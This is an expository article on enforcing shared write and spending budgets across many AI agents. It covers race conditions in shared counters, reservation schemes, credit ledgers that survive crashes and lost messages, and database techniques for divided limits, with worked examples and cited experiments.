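The billing engineer's company could limit writes to 20 for each agent, 60 for each task, 200 a day for each person and 1,000 a day for the fleet. The table shows four situations in which an agent tries to make another write, and how many writes remain under each limit.

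| Situation | Agent | Task | Person | Fleet | Writes it can still make |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One helper has misread a rule and made 20 writes | **0** | 40 | 180 | 900 | 0 |
| Five helpers in one task have made 12 writes each | 8 | **0** | 140 | 700 | 0 |
| The engineer has finished three full tasks and made 20 writes in a fourth | 15 | 40 | **0** | 400 | 0 |
| Five colleagues have used their full 200 each, and the engineer is just starting | 20 | 60 | 200 | **0** | 0 |

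The limit that has run out is a clue to the cause. A refusal at the agent's limit suggests a problem with one helper. A refusal at the task's limit, when no helper has used its full 20, suggests that the job was larger than expected or that several helpers made the same mistake. If only the fleet's limit has run out, somebody has to look across the company for the cause.

The lower limits also keep one bad task from stopping everyone. A task can use at most 60 of the fleet's 1,000 writes, however many helpers it starts. Using all 1,000 would take at least 17 tasks, started by at least five people.

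The fleet ceiling still matters when many tasks each make a few mistakes. Suppose 25 people each run two tasks, all using the same wrong postcode rule. If every task makes 20 bad writes, spread evenly over four helpers, each helper has made only five and each person's agents only 40. No helper, task or person is close to the limit, yet the company has 1,000 bad rows, and only the fleet's count includes them all.

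If the engineer lets the address job make another 60 writes, those should still count towards her limit of 200 and the fleet's ceiling of 1,000. She can judge whether her own job needs more, but she doesn't know what the other 29 people's agents are doing. Someone who can see agent activity across the whole company should decide whether to raise the fleet's ceiling.

### Why the lower limits can add up to more

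With 30 people at 200 writes each, the personal limits add up to 6,000, six times the fleet's ceiling. As with overlapping limits within a task, this is usually deliberate, because most people don't need their full allowance on the same day.

Suppose each person needs 10 writes on an ordinary day and 200 on a busy one, and has a busy day about once in 50 working days. If the busy days are independent of each other, the company needs more than 1,000 writes only when at least four people are busy at once. The chance of that is

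$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.02^k \times 0.98^{30-k} \approx 0.003,$$

or about one working day in 345. If the company instead divided the 1,000 writes equally, each person would get 33, and someone would run out whenever anyone had a busy day. That would happen on about 45% of days, since $1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$. The company could avoid both problems by raising the ceiling to 6,000, but then a fault shared by all the agents could make six times as many bad writes.

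Large services also set individual limits that add up to more than the shared limit. In a 1,000-licence Exchange Online tenant, the mailbox limits add up to 138 times the tenant's limit. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets a default limit of 200 requests a second for saving events to agents' memory, shared across a customer's account in each region. Each user's session may make up to five such requests a second if they include conversation text, so 40 sessions at full speed reach the shared limit. AWS nevertheless allows 5,000 active sessions by default in its two largest regions. Gloo applies the same idea to time in its example of an agent that may spend $10 a day and $200 a month, since 30 days at the daily limit would cost $300.

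The calculation for the 30 people depends on their busy days being independent. At the end of a quarter, half the company may need 200 writes on the same day, and the ceiling will then stop legitimate work. Faults aren't independent either, but the ceiling is meant to stop agents that all go wrong together. Reaching the ceiling doesn't show which has happened, so a person has to check the cause before approving more.

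Someone with a personal limit of 200 may therefore get fewer than 200 writes. The engineer in the last row of the table has made none and still can't start. That may be acceptable for address corrections, but if agents have made 1,000 bad writes, someone has to undo them that day, perhaps with another agent, which the ceiling would also block. The company could cap ordinary work at 900 and keep the last 100 for repairs.

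## Can agents running at the same time share one budget safely?

The most obvious way to write a shared counter fails when agents act at the same moment, even on one machine where nothing has broken, so people who prefer separate limits are right to doubt that version. Programmers have long known how to fix it, and the fix adds little overhead for actions that software can count exactly. It's harder to decide which agents should get the budget when there isn't enough for all of them.

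### How three agents use the last write

Suppose the billing engineer's agents share 20 writes and have made 19. Three helpers each find a bad address at about the same time.

1. The software running the first helper reads the count, sees 19 and concludes that there is room for one more write.
2. Before it records anything, the software running the other two helpers also reads 19 and reaches the same conclusion.
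3. All three helpers change their rows.
4. Each then adds one to the count, which goes to 20, 21 and 22.

Every check was correct when the software made it, but two were out of date by the time the helpers acted. Programmers call this a check-then-act race. It is worse if each helper's software works out 19 + 1 and stores the result, because the count then ends at 20 after 22 writes and an auditor sees nothing wrong.

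The risk depends on the time between checking the budget and recording what was used. For a change to one row, this may be a few milliseconds. For a call to a language model, it is often several seconds, because the software can't calculate the cost until the answer is complete. If a person has to approve the action in between, it could be minutes. Fan-out also tends to start sub-agents together, so their first checks are likely to overlap.

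The fix is to check and update the count in a single step that no other agent can interrupt, as the IETF draft on grants requires. A lock does this by letting only one agent's software use the counter at a time. Alternatively, the software can store the new count only if the old count hasn't changed since it was read, and start again if it has. Either method is enough for one-row writes, because the count goes up before each write and the twenty-first request is refused.

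Before a model call, the software reserves an upper estimate of the cost and releases the lock. After the call, it replaces the estimate with the real amount. If it held the lock until it knew the cost, the agents would have to take turns making calls.

The documentation for Flynn's *budget* package (2026), part of an agent written in Go, describes both methods. By default, Flynn checks the budget first and charges it afterwards, which allows the race, but developers can turn on reservations to prevent it. As documented, however, Flynn accepts a new reservation whenever the amount already spent or reserved is below the limit, without checking whether the new one fits. With $9.90 of a $10 budget committed, it would accept a call that reserves 50 cents, and the total could reach $10.40. The same rule would enforce a limit of 20 one-row writes exactly, because after 19 writes there is still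 room for one more.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for long-running agents. Before sending out an action, the software reserves any limited permission the action needs and repeats its checks instead of relying on an earlier preview. An agent can still use an early check to decide whether a job is worth starting, but that check doesn't reserve any permission for it.

### Overruns in public bug reports

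The most detailed evidence on the race comes from *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by a single author who also built one of the tools it tests. Khan first looked for reports of agents exceeding their budgets in 21 GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. He searched the projects' public issues for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 entries from 2023 to 2026.

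Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents, in which users reported a cost overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. A second person independently sorted the entries into four similar classes. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

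Khan also grouped the entries by cause and assigned 11, from six frameworks, to "delegation fan-out". These were drawn from all 110 entries, not just the 63 confirmed incidents, so some may be feature requests or acknowledged gaps. Agreement on the causes was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44, partly because it was hard to separate fan-out from an agent that keeps retrying. A second reader might have counted eight or 15 cases instead of 11.

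Khan's catalogue shows that developers of several independent frameworks have had trouble with budgets and delegation. He doesn't estimate how common overruns are, and couldn't have, because he looked for projects with signs of the problem. An entry about fan-out also doesn't necessarily involve a race, since sub-agents can overspend together simply because nobody set a limit on their total.

### Five versions of the same test

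Khan then reproduced the race with three child agents that started together and made one model call each. He ran five versions of this test 30 times each, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. He measured costs in units of $0.00001, so the usual cap of 60 units was $0.0006. In the first four versions, the software estimated before each call that it would cost 31 units, but the actual cost was 23.

| Budget for the three children | Cap | Children admitted | Units spent | Trials over the cap |
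| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

With the unlocked counter, each child read a total of zero and found that 31 units would fit under the limit of 60. All three went ahead and together spent 69 units. The children ran in one Python program, which switched to the next child while the previous one waited for the model, so this kind of overspending doesn't require several processors.

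With the lock, the first child reserved 31 units. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, over the cap of 60, so the software refused the other two children. When Khan split the 60 units equally, each child got 20, and none could start because each needed an estimated 31. With a cap of 100, each child got 33, and all three finished.

The locked Python version refused two calls, but the cap required it to refuse only one. The first child reserved 31 units and used 23, so when it finished, the other eight were freed and 37 remained. If the second child had waited until then, it could have reserved the 31 it needed. Two of the three calls would have fitted under the cap, but not all three.

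The Rust version of the locked counter happens to show this more clearly, because Khan used a much shorter prompt there. Each call used only one unit, but the software still reserved 31. All three children could have run using three of the 60 units, yet the software rejected two of them. Khan acknowledges that the different prompt makes the usage in that row incomparable with the others, but the number of children admitted can still be compared.

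Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero, and the program started the children in the same way each time. The 30 trials were therefore close to one trial repeated 30 times, so a result of 30 out of 30 isn't strong statistical evidence. The trials show that the race happens and how a lock stops it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, where calls vary in length and agents start at different times.

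Whether the unlocked counter allows overspending also depends on the cap. Khan tried caps of 50, 60, 69 and 100, and the counter allowed overspending only when the total for the three calls exceeded the cap. A developer who tested it with a generous budget would not see the problem.

Khan's tool uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler stops code from copying a budget or spending one it has already passed on. Khan wrote the race in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. These checks protect developers who forget the lock, but only within a single Rust program, and none of the 21 projects is written in Rust. A correctly locked counter in Python enforced the cap just as well.

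Speed isn't a serious objection to sharing a budget on one machine, either. Khan's budget operations take less than 200 nanoseconds, while Sumner's agents made about one commit every five seconds in the busiest hour of the Bun rewrite.

### Shared pool or separate shares

Even when the count is reliable, the agents that ask first can use up a shared pool and leave nothing for later ones. Splitting the budget gives every agent a share, but some shares go unused while other agents run out.

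Suppose one large region has 30 bad addresses and four small regions have three, two, two and one. The engineer's 20 writes can't cover all 38.

| How the 20 writes are divided | Large region | Four small regions | Unused |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Shared pool, all helpers working at the same pace | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Shared pool, large region's helper well ahead | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four writes for each helper | 4 | 8 | 8 |
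| Four writes for each helper, with unused writes returned | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The first two rows apply the same rule to the same work and differ only in timing, which the engineer doesn't control. A shared pool favors agents that are early or fast, which has little to do with whose corrections matter most.

In a small live test with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, Khan found that a common pool of $0.05 was divided unevenly among four sub-agents. They spent $0.04 in total, so the cap held, but one sub-agent got 11 calls while the others got six, four and two. This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether the calls missed by the sub-agent that got two were important.

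An agent can also waste a shared budget without competing with other agents for it. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models divide a budget among several problems. In one case, a DeepSeek model had ten counted actions for six programming problems. It spent all ten writing a program for one problem and repairing a series of errors, still got a wrong answer, and never opened the other five. In hindsight, eight actions could have solved four of the problems. This case involved only one agent, but a sub-agent that did the same with a shared budget would leave no actions for the others.

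Equal shares might not have been better. Dividing ten actions among six problems gives each problem one, with four left over, but the four solvable problems needed an average of two each.

Ye and Tan offer three ways to set the shares. If the coordinating agent can judge how much work each part involves, it divides the budget in proportion. If it can't, it gives each agent an equal share. In the third method, the agents request amounts and the coordinator decides, with a cap on each request so that no agent claims too much. In the first two methods, the coordinator first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total, for coordination and surprises.

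With 60 writes and a 10% reserve, the engineer's coordinator has 54 to hand out. Three regions sized 3:2:1 would get 27, 18 and 9 writes if the shares were proportional, or 18 each if they were equal. The coordinator might judge size by the number of customers, but the region with the most customers may not have the most bad addresses, which may all come from one careless import into the smallest region.

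Unused shares therefore matter as much as the initial division. In Ye and Tan's scheme, whatever a finished agent didn't spend goes back into a pool together with the reserve:

$$B_{\text{available}} = B_{\text{reserve}} + \sum_{j\ \text{finished}} (b_j - c_j),$$

where $b_j$ is the share that agent *j* received and $c_j$ is what it used. If the helper with 27 writes needs only seven, the pool grows from six to 26, and the coordinator can give some of those to a helper that has run out.

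The formula doesn't subtract what the coordinator has already lent out again, so the software has to track that separately. Otherwise, two helpers could receive the same 20 writes, which is the check-then-act race again. The coordinator must also cancel the finished helper's share before passing it on, because some software, including Claude Code, can resume a sub-agent that has stopped.

Returning unused writes helps less when all the helpers run at once, because a helper that runs out early has to wait until another finishes, and the slowest helper may be the one holding unused writes. Ye and Tan tested three agents in sequence, so their test didn't create this situation.

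*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cap for each sub-agent and an overall budget that the coordinating agent distributes. When the overall budget runs out, the coordinator should stop the remaining agents and work with the results it has. Stopping early suits research, where three good summaries out of five are still useful, but it can be dangerous when one change depends on another. For example, moving a payment from one invoice to another takes two writes, and if the budget runs out between them, the accounts are wrong. The agent should reserve both writes in one step before it makes either. Otherwise, two agents could each reserve one of the last two writes and wait indefinitely for a second.

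*AgentLens* (2026) measured how fixed shares of computer memory affect completed work. It replayed recorded runs of pairs of agent systems under a common memory limit. When the limit was 90% of the pair's peak demand, at least two of every three repetitions failed with fixed budgets for each worker. All of them completed under a policy that adjusted each worker's memory protection at every step. When the limit was 110% of peak demand, the policies performed almost alike.

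*TenonAgent* (2026) found that reserving memory for each agent in advance could make a batch take nearly five times as long as adjusting how many agents ran at once based on the memory they needed. Without any limits, one batch on a small machine took 43 minutes, largely because agents ran out of memory and had to start again, compared with eight minutes with adjustment.

These results support dividing resources flexibly when they are scarce, but only by analogy, because an agent releases its memory when it finishes but can't take back a write it has made.

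### What estimates cost

Reservations keep a shared money budget safe only if the estimates are high enough, but high estimates tie up money that other agents could use. Khan's standard method estimates the input from the request's length in bytes and assumes that the answer will be as long as the developer allows. It reserved 6.2 times the real cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times.

Let *R* be the money left in the pool, *x* the real cost of a call and *k* the factor by which the software over-reserves. The number of calls that can run at the same time is then at most

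$$\frac{R}{k \times x}.$$

With $10 left and calls that cost 10 cents each, 100 calls could run at once if the estimates were exact. At *k* = 6.2, each call reserves 62 cents, so only 16 can. Each call returns what it didn't use, so most of the money can still be spent. But the work is slower, and a remainder of less than 62 cents can go unspent because it is too small for another reservation.

That remainder matters more in a small budget. In another test with Rig, one agent had $0.05 for 40 tasks. Khan's software completed 22 and refused 18, spending $0.0404. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more calls at the average cost, but the average reservation was roughly $0.0104.

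Better estimates are possible. Khan reports that counting the tokens exactly before each call reduces reservations to 1.0–1.1 times the real cost, but adds about one to two seconds each time. A method that learns from earlier calls adds no delay, and its median reservation is 2.1 times the real cost.

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to budget for. Providers charge for reasoning tokens even when users can't see them, and Khan says these models produce 5 to 50 times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones. He observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the real cost. He says the usual limit on output length doesn't cover hidden reasoning, but that may depend on the provider and the setting, so developers should check the model they use. Where a provider offers a separate cap on reasoning, the software can add that amount to its reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a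 cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each call's reservation, so a pool of $0.05 could hold at most three such reservations at once.

The real cost is also uncertain because the software usually takes it from the provider's own usage report. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the true amount, and 666 went over the cap undetected.

Counting actions avoids nearly all of this, since one email to one person is always one unit. The software reserves exactly what the action will use, so *k* is 1 and no safety margin holds back money or concurrency. With 20 emails left, 20 agents can each reserve one and send it at the same time, and the software refuses the twenty-first. The count also doesn't depend on a price list or usage report.

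The advantage disappears when a single command can change an unknown number of rows. Counting the matching rows beforehand isn't fully reliable, because another agent may add more before the command runs. It's safer to accept a command only for a stated number of rows, and to cancel the whole command if it would change more.

### Checking only between turns

Many products check the total only after an agent's turn, as Docker's budgets do, rather than reserving budget or checking before each action. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, describes a cost breaker of this kind. It stops later calls once spending passes a threshold such as $0.05, but it can't cap spending in the turn that crosses the threshold.

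For one agent, the overshoot is at most one turn. For several, it grows with the number running. Let *B* be the budget, *n* the number of agents in the middle of a turn when the recorded total reaches *B*, and *m* the most that any agent can spend in a turn. Just before that moment, the recorded total was below *B*. The turn that reaches the limit can add *m*, and so can each of the other *n* − 1 turns already under way. If no new turn starts afterwards, then

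$$\text{total} < B + n \times m.$$

The overshoot can therefore be almost one full turn for every agent running at that point. The highest possible total is *B* − 1 + *n* × *m* writes. The table applies this formula to the engineer's 20 writes.

| Agents running | Most writes, at one per turn | Most writes, at six per turn |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 24 | 49 |
| 20 | 39 | 139 |
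| 64 | 83 | 403 |

The size of the overshoot doesn't depend on the budget, so it matters less for large budgets. If 20 agents can each spend 50 cents in a turn, they may exceed the budget by almost $10, which is about 10% of a $100 budget but about 200% of a $5 budget.

Khan's tests show how large one late call can be relative to the cap. He ran a single agent behind LiteLLM, a gateway for model calls, with a cap of $0.0054. In his setup, the gateway checked the cost after each call. Average spending was 105% of the cap with an OpenAI model, 113% with a Llama model and 168% with an Anthropic model. He didn't repeat this comparison with several agents sharing a cap, where the bound above allows a larger excess.

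The software could stop the agents earlier, at *B* − *n* × *m*, to leave room for the turns under way. With a $100 budget, they would then stop at $90. But five agents that may each make six writes per turn need a margin of 30 writes, which is more than the engineer's whole budget. When a budget allows only a small number of actions, the software has to check before every action.

### Measurements that are missing

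Khan makes a good case that a locked counter with reservations keeps several agents within one cap on one machine. He says much less about which scheme gets more work done. His overspending tests used agents caught in retry loops, and he reports no long-term use in a real organisation.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this, although they studied rate limits, not budgets. They started 11 Claude Code agents at once on one API key, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They built software to coordinate the agents' requests and tested it mostly with simulated agents and a simulated model provider. Five agents had no trouble with or without the software. In tests with ten or more agents, 72–100% failed without it and 0–18% failed with it.

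In their tests, about 82% of the agents still failed when the only measure was a limit on simultaneous requests. Automatic retries made the biggest difference, which suggests that an agent's response to a refusal deserves as much attention as the counter. But a rate limit refills, so an agent that waits will get its turn, whereas waiting on a budget helps only while other agents hold reservations or shares they may give back.

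A direct comparison would run the same parallel jobs twice with the same total budget, once with a shared pool and once with separate shares. It should record refused actions, finished tasks, unused budget and running time. The jobs should be uneven, like the engineer's regions, and the budget should be close to what they need, because both schemes would finish everything with an ample budget and very little with a tiny one.

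The engineer can get a rough answer sooner from her logs. If some helpers often run out of writes while others have writes left, the shares are too rigid. If the regions that start last often get no writes, the pool needs a cap on each helper.

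## What happens to the count when messages are lost or machines fail?

A locked counter keeps parallel agents within one budget as long as every action reaches the counter and nothing crashes. But the agents, the counter and the database often run on different machines. A message between them can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any machine can stop halfway through a step. The count may then be too low, so the agents can exceed the limit even if the software refuses every request that would take the count past it.

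### Spending that disappears when an agent fails

The simplest error of this kind can occur on a single machine. Common Agent Runtime's *car-multi 0.27.0* is a software library that runs several agents under a shared limit on tokens or dollars. It adds up the spending that agents report when they return and refuses to start another agent once the total reaches the limit. An agent that fails returns no report, so the library leaves out whatever that agent spent. Its developers acknowledge in the source code that the total can be too low.

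Suppose the limit is $5 and ten agents in a row each spend $1 before failing. The recorded total is still zero, so the library would start an eleventh. The same method would be more dangerous for production writes. If one of the billing engineer's helpers corrects 15 addresses and crashes before reporting them, its replacement still has all 20 writes available, so together they can make 35.

Common Agent Runtime also offers a cap on the number of agents, which still holds after these failures. The library raises the agent count before each agent starts and never lowers it, so replacements for failed agents count toward the cap. But the library keeps its counts in the program's memory and starts them at zero for each new budget, so they would presumably reset if the whole program crashed.

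To avoid undercounting, the software can save a record of each action before it happens. It then needs a way to handle recorded actions that may never have happened, since counting them could make the total too high.

### Three payments on a grant of two

Zhu and Wang show how a seemingly sensible answer to that question breaks a budget. A coordinating agent is allowed two payments and allots one to each of two workers, A and B.

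1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The controller, which is the software that manages the workers, waits for a while, decides that A is dead and returns A's unused payment to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator gives that payment to B, which makes it.
5. A's original request, which was only delayed, goes through.

The workers have made three payments on a grant of two. The conservation rule for task trees wouldn't have caught the error, because it checks how the budget is divided and the shares never added up to more than two. The error was treating a payment as unspent because no reply had arrived.

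A longer wait doesn't solve the problem, because when the time runs out, the controller still can't distinguish a lost request from a successful payment whose reply was lost. Returning the unit is safe only if the request was lost.

The agents can also exceed the budget by more than one extra payment. Suppose a network fault blocks all replies from the customer database, while requests still get through. If the controller returns each unconfirmed write to the budget after 30 seconds, the agents can make another 20 writes every 30 seconds, or 2,400 an hour, so the budget limits only the rate of writes and not the total.

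Giving each agent its own budget doesn't avoid this problem. A single agent with one payment left faces the same uncertainty if the reply to its payment request is lost, and it may pay twice if its software assumes the first attempt failed.

### Charging for an action until its outcome is known

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol in which an uncertain action continues to count against the budget. The protocol treats each unit of the budget as a credit with exactly one owner. When the coordinator gives a credit to worker A, the software removes it from the coordinator's balance in the same step. If the two balances are on different machines, the credit is in transit and can't be spent until A's machine accepts it. Each handover has its own identifier, so a repeated message can't create a second credit.

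Before A sends a payment request, its software reserves a credit and saves a record of the intended payment, including the recipient and the maximum amount. It then moves the credit into quarantine and signs a permit for the request. It sends the request only after saving both the move and the permit. If the machine crashes between these steps, the saved records show what the software can safely do next.

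| When the machine crashes | What the records show | What happens to the credit |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Before it saves the reservation | No payment was under way | It is still available |
| After the reservation, before quarantine | The request can't have left | The software can return it |
| After quarantine, before or after sending | The payment may have happened | It stays charged until someone finds out |
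| After it saves the outcome | The payment's result | A repeated reply changes nothing |

Each payment also has an operation key, an identifier that stays the same however often the software sends the request. All requests pass through a gateway that stores each key with its result. If A's software repeats a request, the gateway returns the stored result instead of paying again. The key alone doesn't enforce the budget, because two requests with different keys could still claim the same credit. The gateway also checks the signed permit, which ties the key to one reserved credit and one payment.

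If the reply doesn't arrive, A's software queries the gateway for the key's status. If a receipt shows that the payment was completed, the quarantined credit becomes spent, and any unused part of the reserved maximum is released. For example, if a request reserved $10.00 and three calls but used only $7.30 and one call, $2.70 and two calls go back.

To get the whole credit back, the software needs proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. If the controller replaces A with a new worker, A might still come back and finish what it was doing. To prevent that, the gateway raises the credit's version number and rejects any new request with the old one. This doesn't cancel a payment the gateway has already accepted, so the gateway must also certify that it never accepted A's request. If nobody can establish what happened, an administrator can write the credit off but can't make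 it available again.

### The two payments in the ledger

At every moment, the credits satisfy the equation

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}.$$

Available credits can be used for a new action. Credits in transit are moving between owners. Reserved credits are set aside for a planned action whose request hasn't been released for sending, and quarantined credits are held for an action that may have happened. Committed credits were used for actions that happened, and forfeited credits have been written off by an administrator. The right-hand side is the original grant, so each row of the table adds up to two.

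| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| The coordinator receives the grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It sends one credit to each worker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both workers accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
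| A's software quarantines the credit and sends the request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The controller stops waiting for a reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The gateway confirms A's payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ledger doesn't change when the controller stops waiting. B can't make another payment because no credit is available, and A's late payment uses the credit set aside for it. If the gateway had proved that A's payment never happened, the credit would have become available again and B could have used it.

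The ledger also lets an administrator see why agents have stopped. If a budget of 20 writes has 12 committed and six in quarantine, the agents can make only two more, although the committed count alone would suggest eight. She should investigate the database connection before approving a larger budget.

### When two branches rejoin

The earlier proof of conservation assumed a tree, in which each helper has one parent. In real jobs, branches often rejoin. For example, two regional helpers might consult the same specialist, and a reviewer might then combine their results.

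Suppose the specialist has ten writes left, and both regional helpers include those ten in their reports. Each report is correct, but the reviewer's software adds them together and counts 20 available writes.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by tracking which credits an agent owns as well as how many. The engineer's 60 writes are like tickets numbered 1 to 60. If the specialist holds tickets 41 to 50, both reports refer to those same tickets, so the software does not add them together. It can combine two budgets only if they have no tickets in common, and it must take the tickets from their old owners in the same step. It can store ranges of numbers instead of individual tickets.

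An agent also doesn't gain any budget just by receiving another agent's work. The reviewer can read results from ten helpers without owning any of their remaining writes. If it needs to make a correction itself, a helper has to transfer a credit to it.

### One write on two sides of a broken connection

Continuing to count uncertain actions against the budget doesn't help two machines that can't communicate decide which one may use the last credit. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both that either machine can always use it and that they never both do.

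Suppose the engineer's agents run in two data centres, east and west. One write is left, neither side owns it, and the connection between them fails. There are three cases to consider:

- Only the east receives a request to write. If the budget is to remain usable there, the east has to approve it.
- Only the west receives a request. By the same reasoning, the west has to approve it.
- Both receive a request. The east has exactly the information it had when it was the only one asked, so it approves. The west does too, and the agents make two writes.

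Choosing at random doesn't give a guarantee either. If each side sometimes approves when it is the only one asked, both will sometimes approve at once.

The engineer can make both sides wait until the connection returns, which protects the limit but stops the work. She can let both continue and accept some overspending, as Redpanda's gateway does when it can't read the recorded spending and lets a request through. Or she can assign the write to one side in advance, so that the other side isn't allowed to use it.

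Dividing the budget in advance lets both sides keep working when the connection between them fails, but some of the budget may go unused. Suppose each data centre has ten of the 20 writes when the connection fails. Agents in the east find 14 bad addresses and agents in the west find two. They can correct 12 of the 16, because the east runs out while the west still has eight writes it can't transfer. A single shared pool would have covered all 16 if both sides could have reached it.

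The case for a shared limit is therefore weaker when connections are unreliable. During a failure, each data centre has a separate limit, much as each agent does under the first view, but these limits come from one budget and can't add up to more than it. A company could also give the data centres unequal shares based on expected demand, or move unused writes between them shortly before planned maintenance.

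### Databases have divided limits for decades

Patrick O'Neil published this way of protecting a numerical limit in 1986 as the "escrow transactional method" for databases. The database sets aside part of a quantity for each transaction in progress, so several transactions can change the same number at once without taking it past its limit.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to databases with copies in several parts of the world. Its "bounded counter" turns the difference between a number and its limit into rights to change the number. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights to reduce it by one. With three copies of the database, each might get ten rights, which it can use without contacting the others.

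Copies can also transfer rights to each other. A copy that is running low requests half the difference between them from one that has more. If one has two rights and another has ten, the first requests four, which leaves both with six. The copies do this in the background, so an agent usually wouldn't have to wait.

The method is safe even when a copy has old information about the others. Each copy records all the rights it has used or given away, so its record may only be missing transfers from other copies. It might refuse a write that it could have allowed, but it won't allow one it has no right to make.

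The standard counters for databases with several copies can't enforce such limits, according to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures whose copies can be changed separately and merged later. These counters ensure that all the copies eventually agree on a number, but by then the number may already be past the limit.

Balegas and colleagues tested this with databases in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. They set a counter to 6,000 and had clients reduce it to its limit. The ordinary counter allowed too many reductions, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The bounded counter never went past the limit.

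The faster version of the bounded counter added only about two milliseconds to an operation when traffic was light, compared with about 80 to 160 milliseconds for a round trip between those data centres. Operations took much longer only when a copy had to fetch rights from elsewhere, which happened more often as the counter approached its limit. An action budget would likewise cause most of its delays when it was nearly used up.

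A central counter in one data centre also kept to the limit, but half of all operations failed with 100 clients and 90% failed with 200, because updates collided. A central counter that queued requests might have failed less often.

The bounded counter solves only part of the problem for agents. In these tests, the limit applied to the number in the database, so using a right and changing the number were one operation. When an agent pays a supplier, the company's ledger and the supplier's bank account are in different systems, and one can change without the other. Zhu and Wang therefore add the gateway, the receipts and the quarantine to the older idea of divided rights.

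### When an approximate limit is enough

A company may not need an exact count if its limit refills. In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) studied how a provider could limit a customer's total network traffic across many sites. Suppose ten sites share a limit of 100 megabits a second. If each site allows the full 100, the total can reach 1,000. If each allows only ten, a busy site has to turn traffic away even when other sites have unused capacity.

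Their sites instead exchange estimates of current demand and adjust to them. In one version, each site drops packets (small pieces of the traffic) at random when the estimated total exceeds the limit. If demand is 125 and the limit is 100, each site drops about 20% of its packets. Another version gives each site a share of the limit based on how many of its active connections need more capacity.

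No such system can be perfectly accurate and also respond immediately to a change in demand, because news of the change takes time to reach the other sites. Sending more messages improves the estimates but uses more network capacity. In tests, the version based on connections kept traffic close to a limit of 50 megabits a second with up to 490 limiters. Each limiter used 23 kilobits a second for messages, so all 490 together used about 11 megabits a second, equal to more than a fifth of the traffic they were limiting.

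Raghavan and colleagues also considered a design in which each site subtracts the other sites' reported traffic from its own allowance. They found it impractical for large or unreliable networks, because a site keeps subtracting at the old rate when a new report is late.

These methods suit a limit on requests per minute across a large fleet, where a brief excess usually does little harm and the sites can correct it in the next few seconds. They don't suit the engineer's limit of 20 writes, because a method that is about right on average could still allow 23 deletions on a particular day.

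### What the crash tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol using scripts instead of language models to generate the agents' decisions. This is reasonable because they were testing whether the count survives failures, not whether the agents do good work.

They first used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified system. The system had two credits and two actors, and its events included crashes, timeouts and late payments. The checker reached 16,592 different states and found no violation. When they changed the rules to return a credit after a timeout, the checker found the unsafe refund after a few steps.

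A smaller model covered branches that rejoin. The correct rules passed, while a faulty version produced eight claims on four credits. The faulty version both accepted outdated records and skipped the overlap check, so the result doesn't show what either mistake would do alone.

They then built a prototype that ran the ledger and the gateway as separate programs on one machine, each with its own database. Across ten test cases, they killed a program nine times at awkward moments, such as just before or after it saved a reservation. In other cases, an old worker came back after its replacement had started, or a payment finished late. A separate program checked the saved records and found no violations in any of the ten cases, but it did detect the overspending when they switched on refunds after a timeout.

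These results are good evidence that the basic sequence works, but the tests were small. The prototype didn't transfer credits between ledgers or combine budgets from two branches, so only the models and the written proofs cover those parts. It also wasn't tested under heavy traffic or with a real payment service. Both authors work for Accentrust, which develops governance technology for agents. They haven't released the test code, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

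### The gateway has to know what happened

The guarantee also depends on conditions that a company may find hard to meet. Every action has to pass through the gateway, because an agent with its own database password can make writes that are never counted. The gateway and the ledger also have to be trustworthy. Finally, the gateway must be able to limit how much of the budget each action can use, which is easy for a one-row write but may be impossible for a service that reports its charges only afterwards.

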